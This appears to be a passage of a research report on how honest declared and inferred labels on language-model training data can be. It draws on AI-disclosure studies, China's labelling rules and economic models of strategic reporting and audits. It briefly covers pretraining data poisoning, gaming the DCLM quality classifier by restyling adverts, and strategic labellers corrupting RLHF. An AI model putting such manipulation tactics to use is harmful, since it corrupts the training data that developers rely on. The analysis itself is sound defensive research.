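*What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* (2026) searched the full text of articles, excluding reference lists, and found disclosures in 1.1% of engineering articles from 2024 and 3.7% from 2025. The disclosures were concentrated at Elsevier, which asks for a declaration in a separate section, so the rate partly depends on which publishers ask for one.

He and Bu found that AI text increased as fast in journals with AI policies as in journals without them. About 70% of the journals in the study had a policy, and about two thirds of the 76 papers that disclosed AI use appeared in those journals. Unless those journals published a much smaller share of all the papers, a policy by itself did little to produce disclosures. Some of the policies may have been too new to have an effect.

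Authors declare AI use more often when a submission form asks about it directly. Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues, in *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, examined 82,829 submissions to 13 journals of the JAMA Network, which has required an answer since 2023. Authors declared AI use in 2.7% of them, and the monthly rate rose from 1.6% to 4.2% between September 2023 and May 2025. At *JAMA Network Open* the rate was 4.1%, about 20 times the share of published articles in which Wolfrath and colleagues found a disclosure. The two studies cover different periods, and the form also counts uses such as data analysis. Some declarations may also never appear on the published page, where a crawler collecting training data could find them.

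*Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, by AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues, found that authors disclosed AI use in 5.7% of 25,114 submissions to the BMJ Group, which required them to say whether they had used it. The paper contrasts this with surveys in which 50% to 76% of researchers said they used AI. Those surveys asked about researchers' work in general, not a particular manuscript, so the comparison overstates how much AI use went undisclosed.

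Disclosure rates were far higher at two computer science conferences. In *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026) found disclosures of AI use in 40% of papers accepted at EMNLP 2025 and 64% of papers submitted to ICLR 2026. Both conferences have disclosure policies, and computer scientists tend to be more open about using AI.

| Study | Papers | Disclosed AI use |
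|---|---|---|
| He and Bu | Papers in many fields, 2023 to early 2025 | 0.1% |
| Wolfrath and colleagues | *JAMA Network Open* articles, 2022 to early 2025 | 0.2% |
| Perlis and colleagues | JAMA Network submissions, 2023 to 2025 | 2.7% |
| *What Changed in Engineering Writing After Generative AI Chat Assistants* | Engineering articles, 2025 | 3.7% |
| AlFayyad and colleagues | BMJ Group submissions, 2024 | 5.7% |
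| Fourie | Economics working papers, July to October 2026 | About 20% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | EMNLP papers, 2025 | 40% |
| Mohapatra and Pruthi | ICLR submissions, 2026 | 64% |

A high disclosure rate does not guarantee informative labels. Mohapatra and Pruthi surveyed 109 researchers, who consistently expected a disclosure to state that the authors take responsibility for the AI-assisted work, but 98% of the statements at EMNLP and 77% of those at ICLR left this out. Authors most often disclosed polishing text and editing code, while the surveyed researchers thought disclosure most necessary for tasks such as proposing hypotheses. None of the four major computing societies' policies specified which details a disclosure should contain. Authors given vague instructions may settle on a safe phrase that fits almost any paper, and a model could learn very little from it.

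Some authors admit that they deliberately didn't disclose their use of AI. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* cites a 2025 *Nature* survey that asked researchers whether they had used AI to write a section of a paper without disclosing it. Among mid-career researchers, 17% said yes and another 47% said they had not but would be willing to. Alves heard at the peer review congress about a survey of 159 reviewers in China, of whom nearly 60% had used AI and only 29% had declared it.

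Confusion about journals' rules also contributes to nondisclosure. *Variability in Journal and Publisher Policies on Artificial Intelligence Use* discusses an earlier finding of 90% detected AI use and 1% disclosure. It argues that deliberate noncompliance is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since journals' rules conflict and detectors may be too sensitive.

### A conference that checked every declaration

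Most journals do not routinely test what authors declare. NeurIPS, a large AI conference, did so in 2026 for its position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. Authors could use AI only for copy-editing and similar small edits, and had to state how they had used it and attest that they had followed the rule. NeurIPS (2026) then ran about 970 submissions through Pangram, a commercial detector that scores each paper by the share of its passages it flags.

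The organizers rejected 178 papers, or 18.4% of all submissions, and asked for earlier drafts of 123 others as proof that the authors had followed the rule. A score of 0.9 was normally enough for rejection without appeal. The threshold was 0.5 for authors who had denied using AI or had not answered the question, and this lower threshold accounted for 22 of the rejections.

About 600 papers had published scores of at least 0.5, and for about 300 of these the organizers neither rejected the paper nor requested evidence. If the organizers applied their thresholds consistently, those 300 papers' authors had all declared some use of AI. This rough estimate suggests that denying AI use or not mentioning it was uncommon among papers with middling scores. For the 178 rejected papers, the authors had still attested that they followed the rule, so if the detector was right, most of the misreporting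 was about how much AI they had used.

The organizers also tested the detector on 159 papers from a 2022 conference, held before ChatGPT existed. None scored 0.5 or more, but with a sample of that size, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2%. The organizers divided the submissions into shorter passages than the detector normally uses, so that a few AI-written sentences wouldn't cause a long passage to be flagged. This made the test more lenient. Of ten papers written entirely by ChatGPT, only seven reached 0.9. Copy-editing by AI triggered no flags in a test on passages from ten papers, though that is a very small sample.

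The disclosure rule affects how many authors declare AI use. At ICLR 2026, where authors could admit to light editing without risk, 64% of submissions disclosed AI use, while the same detector classified about 1% of accepted papers as AI-generated.

### China's rules on labelling AI-generated content

China's rules for labeling AI-generated content, which took effect on September 1, 2025, combine declared, recorded and inferred labels. They cover text, images, audio and video. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) contains an unofficial English translation. Article 6 requires platforms to look for evidence in a fixed order and to word the notice to viewers according to what they find.

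| Evidence | Notice to viewers |
|---|---|
| The file's metadata contains a label from the service that generated it | The content is AI-generated |
| No such metadata, but the user declares that the content is AI-generated | The content might be AI-generated |
| Neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected of being AI-generated |

A user's admission thus counts as stronger evidence than a detector's result but weaker evidence than a record made by software. This is a cautious choice, since people have little reason to claim falsely that their own work is synthetic. According to Inside Privacy's *China Releases New Labeling Requirements for AI-Generated Content*, platforms must also record in the file's metadata whether the content is confirmed, possible or suspected AI output. Anyone who later trained a model on the file could therefore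 see how strong the evidence for the label was.

Article 10 of China's AI content labeling rules requires users to declare AI-generated content when they post it and forbids anyone to maliciously delete, alter or forge labels. Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws. The rules do not require platforms to run detectors. Yu Yonghe, an official at the Cyberspace Administration of China, explained in February 2026 that regulators had considered platforms' abilities and costs (translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*). Some platforms use detectors anyway. Caixin Global's *China Enforces AI Content Labeling Rules to Curb Misuse* (2025) reports that the video app Douyin asks creators to declare AI use and labels suspected content itself when they do not.

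Yu wrote that major platforms such as Douyin and Weibo had added notices to more than 220 million pieces of content in the first four months. Yu did not break down the total by the three kinds of evidence or give an error rate. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that authorities removed over 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against more than 49,000 accounts. That campaign also targeted false information, impersonation and vulgar content, so these figures do not show how often users failed to declare AI use.

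Platforms outside China have similar arrangements. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found 13 that add labels themselves, either when users break the disclosure rules or when no rule requires users to disclose. Only a few take further action against users who break the rules, and only Pinterest and Vimeo let users appeal when their own work is labelled by mistake. *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) points out that the platforms' reports to a European Union database do not show how much AI content they identify or label. The platforms' rules also differ. For example, TikTok's covers realistic-looking scenes and people, while YouTube's covers photorealistic content, so an honest creator might have to label a video on one site but not on another.

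### Channels that could carry an intent label

A label for purpose would need a standard place where authors can write it and crawlers can find it. The most prominent recent effort to standardize signals to AI developers is by the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. Its AI Preferences group started work in 2025 on a short vocabulary for telling crawlers what they may do with a text. In the 2025 drafts, site owners who object to AI training can write "train-ai=n", either in the file that already holds their instructions for crawlers or in the information that their server sends with each page. The group had planned to finish in August 2025, but the vocabulary was still a draft at the end of that year.

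These labels express permission and do not describe a text's purpose. A satirist and a news agency could both refuse training, or both allow it. A preference also cannot be false in the way a statement of purpose can, so even wide use of the vocabulary would provide no evidence about authors' honesty. Wide use would still help intent labels in practice, because crawlers would already be reading a field that publishers fill in.

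Schema.org, a vocabulary that the large search engines created for describing web pages, comes closer in meaning. It already has separate types for satirical articles, opinion pieces and advertisers' content. As with the keywords tag, publishers write the type in the page's code, where visitors do not normally see it.

*A Faceted Proposal for Transparent Attribution of AI-Assisted Text Production* (Xexéo, 2026) proposes a more detailed scheme for describing the part AI played in producing a text. Its labels can apply to a document, a section or a single paragraph, and "Intent" is one of their six properties. A similar scheme could label the purpose of each part of a page separately, for instance when a news report ends with a joke.

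### Motives, checks and penalties

The cases differ in what people gained by mislabelling, whether anyone could find out, and what happened if they did.

| Label | Gain from a false or missing label | Check | Penalty | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keywords meta tag | More visitors | Comparison with the page | Google ignored everyone's tags | No error rate |
| Website ratings | Effort saved; no risk of being filtered by rating | Little | Little | Low uptake |
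| App privacy labels | The app looks safer | Network traffic | The store can remove the app | At least 16% of apps sent undeclared data |
| AI use, *JAMA Network Open* | No suspicion from editors or readers | A detector, used only by researchers afterwards | None reported | 3% of flagged articles disclosed |
| AI use, NeurIPS position papers | The paper stays in the running | A detector, used on every paper | Rejection | 18% of papers rejected |
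| AI content in China | No visible notice | Metadata; detection is optional | Left to other laws | No error rate |

Each figure in the last column has a different denominator, so the column can't be used to rank the groups by honesty. The clearest pattern is that missing labels were a bigger problem than false ones wherever omitting a label had no consequences for the author.

In the *JAMA Network Open* data, the detector flagged 40% of the articles that disclosed AI use, compared with 2.6% of those that did not and 2.7% of all articles. Knowing that an article had no disclosure therefore barely changed the chance that it was flagged. A developer who treated every such article as human-written would create many false labels that no author had declared. Leaving these texts unlabelled would be safer, as would giving authors an explicit way to decline to answer, as the fan-fiction site AO3 does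 with its warnings.

Intent labels would probably be less accurate for some purposes than for others. A humour site has little to lose by declaring satire, but an advertiser posing as a customer would give up the whole benefit of the disguise. AI disclosure is more like the advertiser's case, because authors feared that admitting AI use would count against them. The error rates recorded for AI disclosure may therefore be too high for labels such as "fiction" and "joke", and about right for "advertisement".

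Intent labels would be harder to check than most of these labels. Network traffic can prove a privacy label wrong, and AI-text detectors can be tested on papers written before chatbots existed, but there is no comparable body of text in which every author's purpose is known. Many intent labels would also have to come from people who don't answer to an editor or app store. NeurIPS rejected papers, but a model developer can only ignore the label on an anonymous web page or leave the page out of the training data.

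A developer also cannot assume that accurate labels will stay accurate. Authors now mark their work as opinion or satire for human readers, who would complain about a false label. The keywords tag shows that labels can become unreliable when a machine rewards particular words and people cannot see them. Training labels would be less prone to this if they were visible on the page, where a false label would mislead readers as well as the model.

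## When authors gain by mislabelling, and what keeps labels honest

Economists have modelled how far a listener can believe someone with a stake in the answer. They built the models for job markets, stock analysts and search engines, so applying them to training labels requires some inference.

### Labels that cost nothing to write

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes a company, Rayco, that can give an applicant named Sally either a demanding job or an undemanding one. Sally knows her ability, but Rayco does not. Her talk is cheap, meaning that what she says does not in itself make her better or worse off. Suppose the undemanding job would bore her if her ability were high, and the demanding one would overwhelm her if it were low. She and Rayco then want the same match, so she has no reason to lie and Rayco can believe her.

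Now suppose that the demanding job pays better and Sally wants it whatever her ability. A less able Sally would also claim to be able, so Rayco learns nothing from the claim. In Farrell and Rabin's example, Rayco gains 1 by giving an able Sally the demanding job, 3 by giving a less able Sally the undemanding job, and nothing from a mismatch. If both kinds of applicant are equally likely, the undemanding job is worth 1.5 to Rayco on average and the demanding one 0.5. Rayco therefore ignores Sally's claim and offers her the undemanding job, even if she is able to do the demanding one.

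A satirist who doesn't want a model to repeat jokes as fact is like Sally in the first case. A hidden advertiser is like Sally in the second, because the label "informative" helps the advertiser most, whatever the advertisement's real purpose. If a developer stops using the label because of such advertisers, honest authors lose its benefit too.

A speaker's and a listener's interests often coincide only in part. Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, studied a speaker who always wants the listener to believe a value somewhat higher than the true one. They showed that this speaker will in effect report only a range that contains the true value. Kono and Kandori (2021) found and corrected errors in part of the proof, but the result still holds.

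Suppose authors rate the quality of their own texts from 0 to 1, all values are equally common, and every author wants the developer to treat the text as 0.1 better than it is. The developer can't trust exact ratings, because every author would inflate them, but it can trust two broad grades if the boundary between them is 0.3. It then treats texts in the lower grade as worth 0.15 and texts in the upper grade as worth 0.65, the averages of the two ranges. An author whose text is worth exactly 0.3 wants the developer to believe 0.4, which is halfway between those averages, so that author has no preference between the grades. Authors whose texts are worth less than 0.3 prefer the lower grade, and authors whose texts are worth more prefer the upper one.

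No finer scale would stay honest in this example. If authors wanted to exaggerate by only 0.02, a scale with up to five grades could stay honest. If they wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the ratings would contain no information. This limits declared quality labels in particular, since Fan and colleagues' models learned more from a quality score with about 25 values than from one with three.

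Statements that carry no penalty for lying can also fail to inform when the speaker and listener have the same interests. Sobel (2007) explains in *Signaling Games* that there is always a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the listener ignores the messages and the speaker therefore has no reason to choose them carefully. A new labelling scheme could get stuck this way, with authors ticking boxes at random because no developer uses the labels. Farrell and Rabin consider this outcome implausible when people share a language, because listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. That favours plain words such as "satire" over arbitrary codes.

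*Sorting through Cheap Talk* applies the theory to a large online labour market, where an experiment let employers state how much they were willing to pay for more experienced workers. In the paper's model, these statements can be informative under certain conditions even though they cost nothing to make, because job-seekers use them to decide both where to apply and what wage to ask for. An employer who exaggerated would attract better applicants but also higher wage demands. A label stating a text's purpose would be similarly believable if a false one brought the author a comparable disadvantage.

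### Labels that are costly to falsify

The opposite extreme from free talk is a setting where speakers can stay silent but cannot lie. Sobel shows that if everyone in this setting wants to look as good as possible, silence no longer conceals a speaker's quality. The best speakers prove their quality. The next best are then the best of those still silent, so they prove theirs too, and this continues until listeners can assume the worst of anyone who says nothing. But the argument works only if speakers can prove their claims. Authors cannot prove what they meant, so a developer cannot assume the worst of an author who leaves out an intent label.

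Most lies are possible, but speakers have some reason to avoid them. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists as deterrents penalties after an audit, the effort of falsifying evidence, and a dislike of lying that experiments have found even when lying carries no penalty and takes no effort. In Kartik's model, each further step away from the truth meets a stronger deterrent than the last, so small exaggerations meet little. Nearly every speaker exaggerates, and listeners adjust for it. A speaker who told the truth would therefore seem worse than they were, so the exaggeration continues even though it deceives nobody.

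Kartik's equations can be applied to the quality ratings. Let $r(t)$ be the rating that an author claims for a text of true quality $t$, let $b$ be the exaggeration authors want the developer to believe, and let $k$ be the strength of the lying cost. If losses from lies and from misjudgements both grow with the square of the distance, claims follow

$$r'(t) = \frac{b}{k\,(r(t) - t)}$$

The exaggeration settles where claims rise exactly as fast as quality, at $r(t) - t = b/k$. With $b = 0.1$ and $k = 2$, most authors overstate their rating by about 0.05. The developer can subtract that amount and recover the true value, whereas ratings with no penalty for exaggeration supported only two grades. The exception is the top of the scale, which leaves authors too little room to exaggerate. About 7% of all authors claim a perfect 1, and the developer cannot tell them apart. A stronger penalty brings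 claims closer to the truth, and as the penalty approaches zero, the ratings shrink back to a few broad grades.

"Informative" may be the top of the scale for labels of purpose, because both honest reporters and hidden advertisers want it. If so, a deterrent to lying would be most effective at separating out the authors who gain least from the label. Existing deterrents include legal penalties and moral constraints (Kartik et al., 2007), and a false label that readers could see would also annoy them.

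Listeners who take statements at face value also change a speaker's incentives. Kartik shows that when some listeners are this credulous, a speaker loses by exaggerating too much, since these listeners will believe even a wild exaggeration. But the speaker still does best by stating the exaggeration that he wants them to believe, rather than the truth. A language model may somewhat resemble such a listener, because the models in Krasheninnikov and colleagues' experiment absorbed false statements that carried a previously reliable tag.

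### How much weight a manipulable label deserves

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) shows why a developer makes a mistake by relying on a label as much as its accuracy on existing documents suggests, if authors learn how the label is used. One of the paper's examples is a search engine that ranks websites by their text and metadata.

In a simple version of their model, a site has a true quality $\eta$ and its owner has a gaming ability $\gamma$, which stands for skill at manipulation or interest in it. The search engine sees a signal $x$ and gives it a weight $\beta$ when it estimates quality. Owners manipulate more when the weight is higher:

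$$x = \eta + \beta\gamma$$

If quality and gaming ability are unrelated and each has a variance of 1, the average squared error of the best estimate with weight $\beta$ is

$$(1-\beta)^2 + \beta^4$$

The first term is the error from underusing the signal, and the second is the error that manipulation adds. Before anyone manipulates the signal, its accuracy justifies a weight of 1.

| Policy | Weight | Average squared error |
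|---|---|---|
| Ignore the signal | 0 | 1.00 |
| Use the weight that past accuracy justified | 1 | 1.00 |
| Re-estimate the weight until it stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commit to the best weight in advance | 0.59 | 0.29 |

In this example, trusting the signal's past record is as bad as ignoring the signal. Re-estimating the weight removes most of the error, because the search engine learns from data that already contain manipulation. A slightly lower weight, 0.59, does better still because it gives owners less reason to manipulate. But it is hard to maintain, because once owners have responded to it, the new data justify raising it to 0.74.

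Ordinary training resembles re-estimation, because a model learns how labels relate to texts in the latest data, but only as far as false labels can be detected from the data. To make the model rely on labels less than this, a developer would have to weaken them deliberately, for example by replacing some at random. None of the pretraining experiments tried this. A single developer might also gain nothing by doing so. Frankel and Kartik point out that in a competitive market, any one bank that underused credit data would only put itself at a disadvantage. Authors who write for many models would also hardly notice one developer's policy.

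The model assumes that some owners are better at gaming their signals than others. If all owners inflated their signals equally, the search engine could subtract the inflation and lose nothing. The best weight to give the signals falls towards zero only as manipulation becomes very easy, which may have been the case for the keywords tag that Google came to ignore.

### Declared labels and a classifier on the same documents

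A calculation with invented figures shows how much dishonesty a developer could tolerate. Suppose one document in five is manipulative, meaning that it tries to sell or persuade while appearing to inform. The other four are informative, and their authors label them so. The author of a manipulative document labels it "informative" with probability $m$ and otherwise admits its purpose. The share of manipulative text under the label "informative" is then

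$$\frac{0.2m}{0.8 + 0.2m}$$

If 20% of the documents in a corpus are manipulative, a classifier that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the others would pass manipulative documents amounting to 2% of the corpus and good ones amounting to 76%. About 2.6% of the documents it passes (2/78) would be manipulative.

| Probability $m$ of a false label | Declared label alone | Classifier alone | Both, if their errors are independent |
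|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 2.6% | 0% |
| 10.5% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 0.3% |
| 50% | 11.1% | 2.6% | 1.3% |
| 100% | 20% | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Declared labels alone give cleaner text than the classifier only if fewer than about 10.5% of manipulative authors lie. That threshold is the share of manipulative documents the classifier misses divided by the share of good documents it keeps (0.10/0.95), so it does not depend on how common manipulation is. The threshold is demanding, given that only 3% of the flagged articles in *JAMA Network Open* disclosed AI use, although not disclosing is different from making a false statement.

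In this example, a developer who trains on labelled bad text would get a purer set from authors' admissions than from the classifier. The documents that authors admit are manipulative include no good text, while 18% of those the classifier flags are harmless. The set from authors would be smaller, though, when many authors lie.

With $m$ at 50%, using both labels halves the contamination from 2.6% to 1.3%. This assumes that the classifier is as likely to catch a liar as an author who admits the purpose. But an advertiser who chooses a false label also has a reason to make the text look informative. If every document that the classifier misses comes from a liar, adding the declared label removes nothing and the contamination stays at 2.6%. If liars disguise their texts and the classifier catches only half of them, contamination rises to 6.2%, even with both labels.

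A low average can also hide a serious problem. Poisoning studies such as Souly, Rando and colleagues' *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) imply that a few bad documents can matter even in a very large training set, and that some can survive filtering.

### Text written to earn a good score

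When labels are inferred from the text, authors can't declare a false one, but they can change the text that the classifier reads. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between a Jury, which publishes a classifier, and a Contestant, who can spend effort or money to alter their features before being classified. The Jury wants to classify the Contestant by their original features.

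Their example is a school that admits children from homes with many books, because such children tend to do well. Parents who know the rule can buy books that nobody reads. Suppose admission is worth 2 units to a family and each book costs 0.05, so a family would buy up to 40 books to get in. A school that wants children from homes with more than 50 books should therefore ask for 90. Families that started with more than 50 will buy enough to qualify, and the rest will not find it worthwhile. The rule selects the right children, but many deserving families have to buy useless books. Honest writers could face a similar burden if they had to imitate the style that a classifier scores most highly.

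Raising the threshold works only when faking the feature takes effort or has a drawback for the person doing it. Hardt and colleagues tested the approach on 7,076 short reviews from the Brazilian site Apontador, half of them spam. They assumed that spammers could easily write more words but would lose business by removing a link or telephone number. Their classifier was more accurate than a standard one even when there was little gaming, and even when these assumptions were partly wrong. However, they simulated the gaming by calculating how spammers ought to respond, and did not observe real responses.

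When costs are less orderly, Hardt and colleagues proved that even an approximately optimal classifier can be too hard to compute, and *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) likewise describes finding a global optimum as intractable. Keeping the classifier secret is not a dependable alternative, because details can leak and outsiders can often work out its rule from its decisions.

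The quality classifiers used in pretraining are public. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) describes the one behind DCLM, the web collection that Gao and colleagues used. DCLM's developers trained the classifier to distinguish random web text from a mixture of synthetic instruction-answer pairs and popular answers from the Reddit forum r/ExplainLikeImFive. A document scores well if it resembles that mixture, so an author could probably raise an advertisement's score by rewriting it as a friendly explanation, without making it more honest.

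*Gaperon* (2025) gives indirect evidence that format matters. It inserted questions from standard benchmarks into a large collection of documents and ranked everything with four quality classifiers. It concluded that the DCLM classifier in particular would increase the share of leaked benchmark questions in training data, and linked this to the classifier's own training examples. Nobody wrote those questions to deceive the classifier, but someone who wanted a high score could exploit the same preference.

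Some curators already expect crude tricks. *TBDFiltering* (2026) uses a language model to score web pages, with instructions to give zero to text that keyword stuffing has made unreadable. Hidden advertising is usually easy to read, so this rule would not catch it.

People who label other people's text can also have their own interests. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) examines methods that train a model on several people's preferences between answers. It proves that two existing methods reward misreporting, and that in the worst case a single strategic labeller can make the result arbitrarily bad. In its example, that person exaggerates a preference about something the others don't care about and so gains influence over everything else. These are mathematical results, so they don't show how often labellers do this.

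In practice, declared and inferred labels therefore differ in how much work it takes to fake them. An author can falsify a declared label with one word, whereas fooling a classifier requires disguising the text itself. That once took skill, but a language model can now restyle a text with almost no effort from the author, so the classifier's advantage is shrinking.

### Checks on the text and on the author

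The simplest remedy is to use a classifier to compare each declared label with the text. In the worked example with $m$ at 50%, the classifier would flag 13 of every 90 documents labelled "informative", and nine of those 13 labels would be false. Because the other four authors were honest, a mismatch should prompt a closer look rather than automatic punishment. The check is weakest for deadpan satire and skilful disguises. None of the pretraining experiments measured how checking authors' labels in this way affects the model.

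A developer could instead look at who wrote the label. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) compares a classifier that reads tweets with one that uses only the account's behaviour. Each classifier's score is the chance that it ranks a random bot as more suspicious than a random human. Rewriting the bots' tweets to match human habits in links, hashtags, mentions and capital letters lowered the text classifier's score from 0.842 to 0.785. The behaviour classifier's score stayed at 0.981.

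The second result was certain in advance, because rewriting tweets does not change an account's history. A manipulator could also buy an old account or build up a normal-looking one, but that takes time and money, so a record of past behaviour is harder to fake than a label. The study concerns bots on social media and did not test whether an author's record predicts honest labels in training data.

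Verifying an author's identity gives the author something to lose by mislabelling, though it doesn't reveal what the author meant. Sobel gives the example of the diploma on a doctor's wall, which patients can reasonably assume is real because forging one carries large penalties. Kartik similarly notes that stock analysts exaggerate less when their pay and reputation depend on accuracy. A reputation system would have little effect if a banned author could return under a new name the next day, but requiring legal names would exclude many honest people who write anonymously.

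### Payments that reward truthful reports

Economists have also designed payment schemes that make honesty worthwhile when nobody can check the answer. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) describes one family of these schemes, peer prediction, which Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced in 2005. Each person's payment depends on how their report compares with others' reports on the same matter.

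Chen, Shen and Zheng (2020), in *Truthful Data Acquisition via Peer Prediction*, apply peer prediction to buying data for machine learning. The buyer has no test data and pays each provider according to the mutual information between that provider's data and everyone else's. A provider who submitted the same value every time would expect to earn nothing, because a constant has no mutual information with the other data. Chen and colleagues prove that honest reporting is always an equilibrium, meaning that no provider gains by lying if all the others are honest.

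The condition about the others is a weakness. *Impact of Social Learning on Privacy-Preserving Data Collection* (2019) points out that participants can also agree to send the same uninformative report. Intent labels add a further difficulty, because only the author knows what they meant. The developer would have to compare the author's label with readers' guesses, which often missed the sarcasm in Oprea and Magdy's data. An author who knew that a joke was likely to be missed would earn more by calling it sincere, so a simple payment for agreement would discourage honesty in the cases where it is most valuable.

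*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) applies a related method to language models. Several models judge another model's answers and receive higher scores for informative agreement with one another. This is a way to improve answers without further training, and it does not involve labels on documents. Payment also creates problems, as when chatbot users sent spam to get more paid questions.

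### Audits

An audit is a thorough check of a few labels, with a penalty for false ones. If $g$ is the gain from a false label, $p$ the chance of being caught and $P$ the penalty, lying does not pay when

$$g < pP$$

Suppose a false label is worth $1 to an author, the developer audits 1% of documents, and an audit exposes 60% of false labels. The chance of being caught is 0.6%, so the penalty must exceed $167 to deter lying. Audits of intent will sometimes condemn honest authors too, which weakens the incentive to be honest. The required penalty then depends on the difference between a liar's chance of being penalised and an honest author's. If audits wrongly condemn 5% of the honest labels they check, the difference is 0.55 percentage points and the penalty must exceed $182.

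A model developer can rarely fine a website but can stop trusting its labels. If each trusted label is worth about $1 to the publisher, the threat of losing that trust is enough to deter mislabelling only if the publisher expects to post more than about 180 more pages. It could deter a newspaper or a large shop, but would do little to deter an anonymous author with a single page.

The closest test on training data concerns paid annotators. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) studies how a company can monitor people who compare answers for training language models. The company mixes in "golden questions" whose answers it already knows. The paper recommends using questions that have highly certain answers and the same format as the ordinary ones, so that annotators cannot recognize them. In its experiments, these questions revealed annotators' behaviour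 better than the usual attention checks, which tell people to choose a particular option.

The paper also finds that strategic behaviour makes monitoring much less efficient. In standard statistics, the chance of a wrong verdict falls exponentially as the number of checked answers $n$ grows. When annotators adjust their effort to the test, the corresponding rate is only $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. By that formula, checking 400 answers instead of 100 improves the result by a factor of about 2.3.

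Golden questions are hard to use with authors. A company can check an annotator with a question whose answer it already knows, but authors label their own documents, and the developer does not know what the authors meant. An auditor would need other evidence, such as a payment from an advertiser or a written explanation like those Oprea and Magdy collected.

Developers could make better use of a limited number of audits by choosing documents whose label and text disagree. In the worked example with $m$ at 50%, auditing a random 1% of the documents labelled "informative" gives each liar a 1% chance of an audit. If the developer does the same number of audits but only on documents that the classifier flags, a liar's chance rises to 6.2%. The necessary penalty then falls from $182 to about $27, or from about 180 future pages to 27. Liars who disguise their texts well would escape these targeted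 audits, so the developer would have to keep some audits random.

Developers also partly control how much authors gain by lying. If developers exclude texts whose authors admit to persuasion, every persuasive author who wants to influence the model has a reason to lie. Conditional training can keep such texts and label them, so an honest author loses less. An advertiser who needs to hide the persuasion would still lie, but a campaign group or opinion writer might not.
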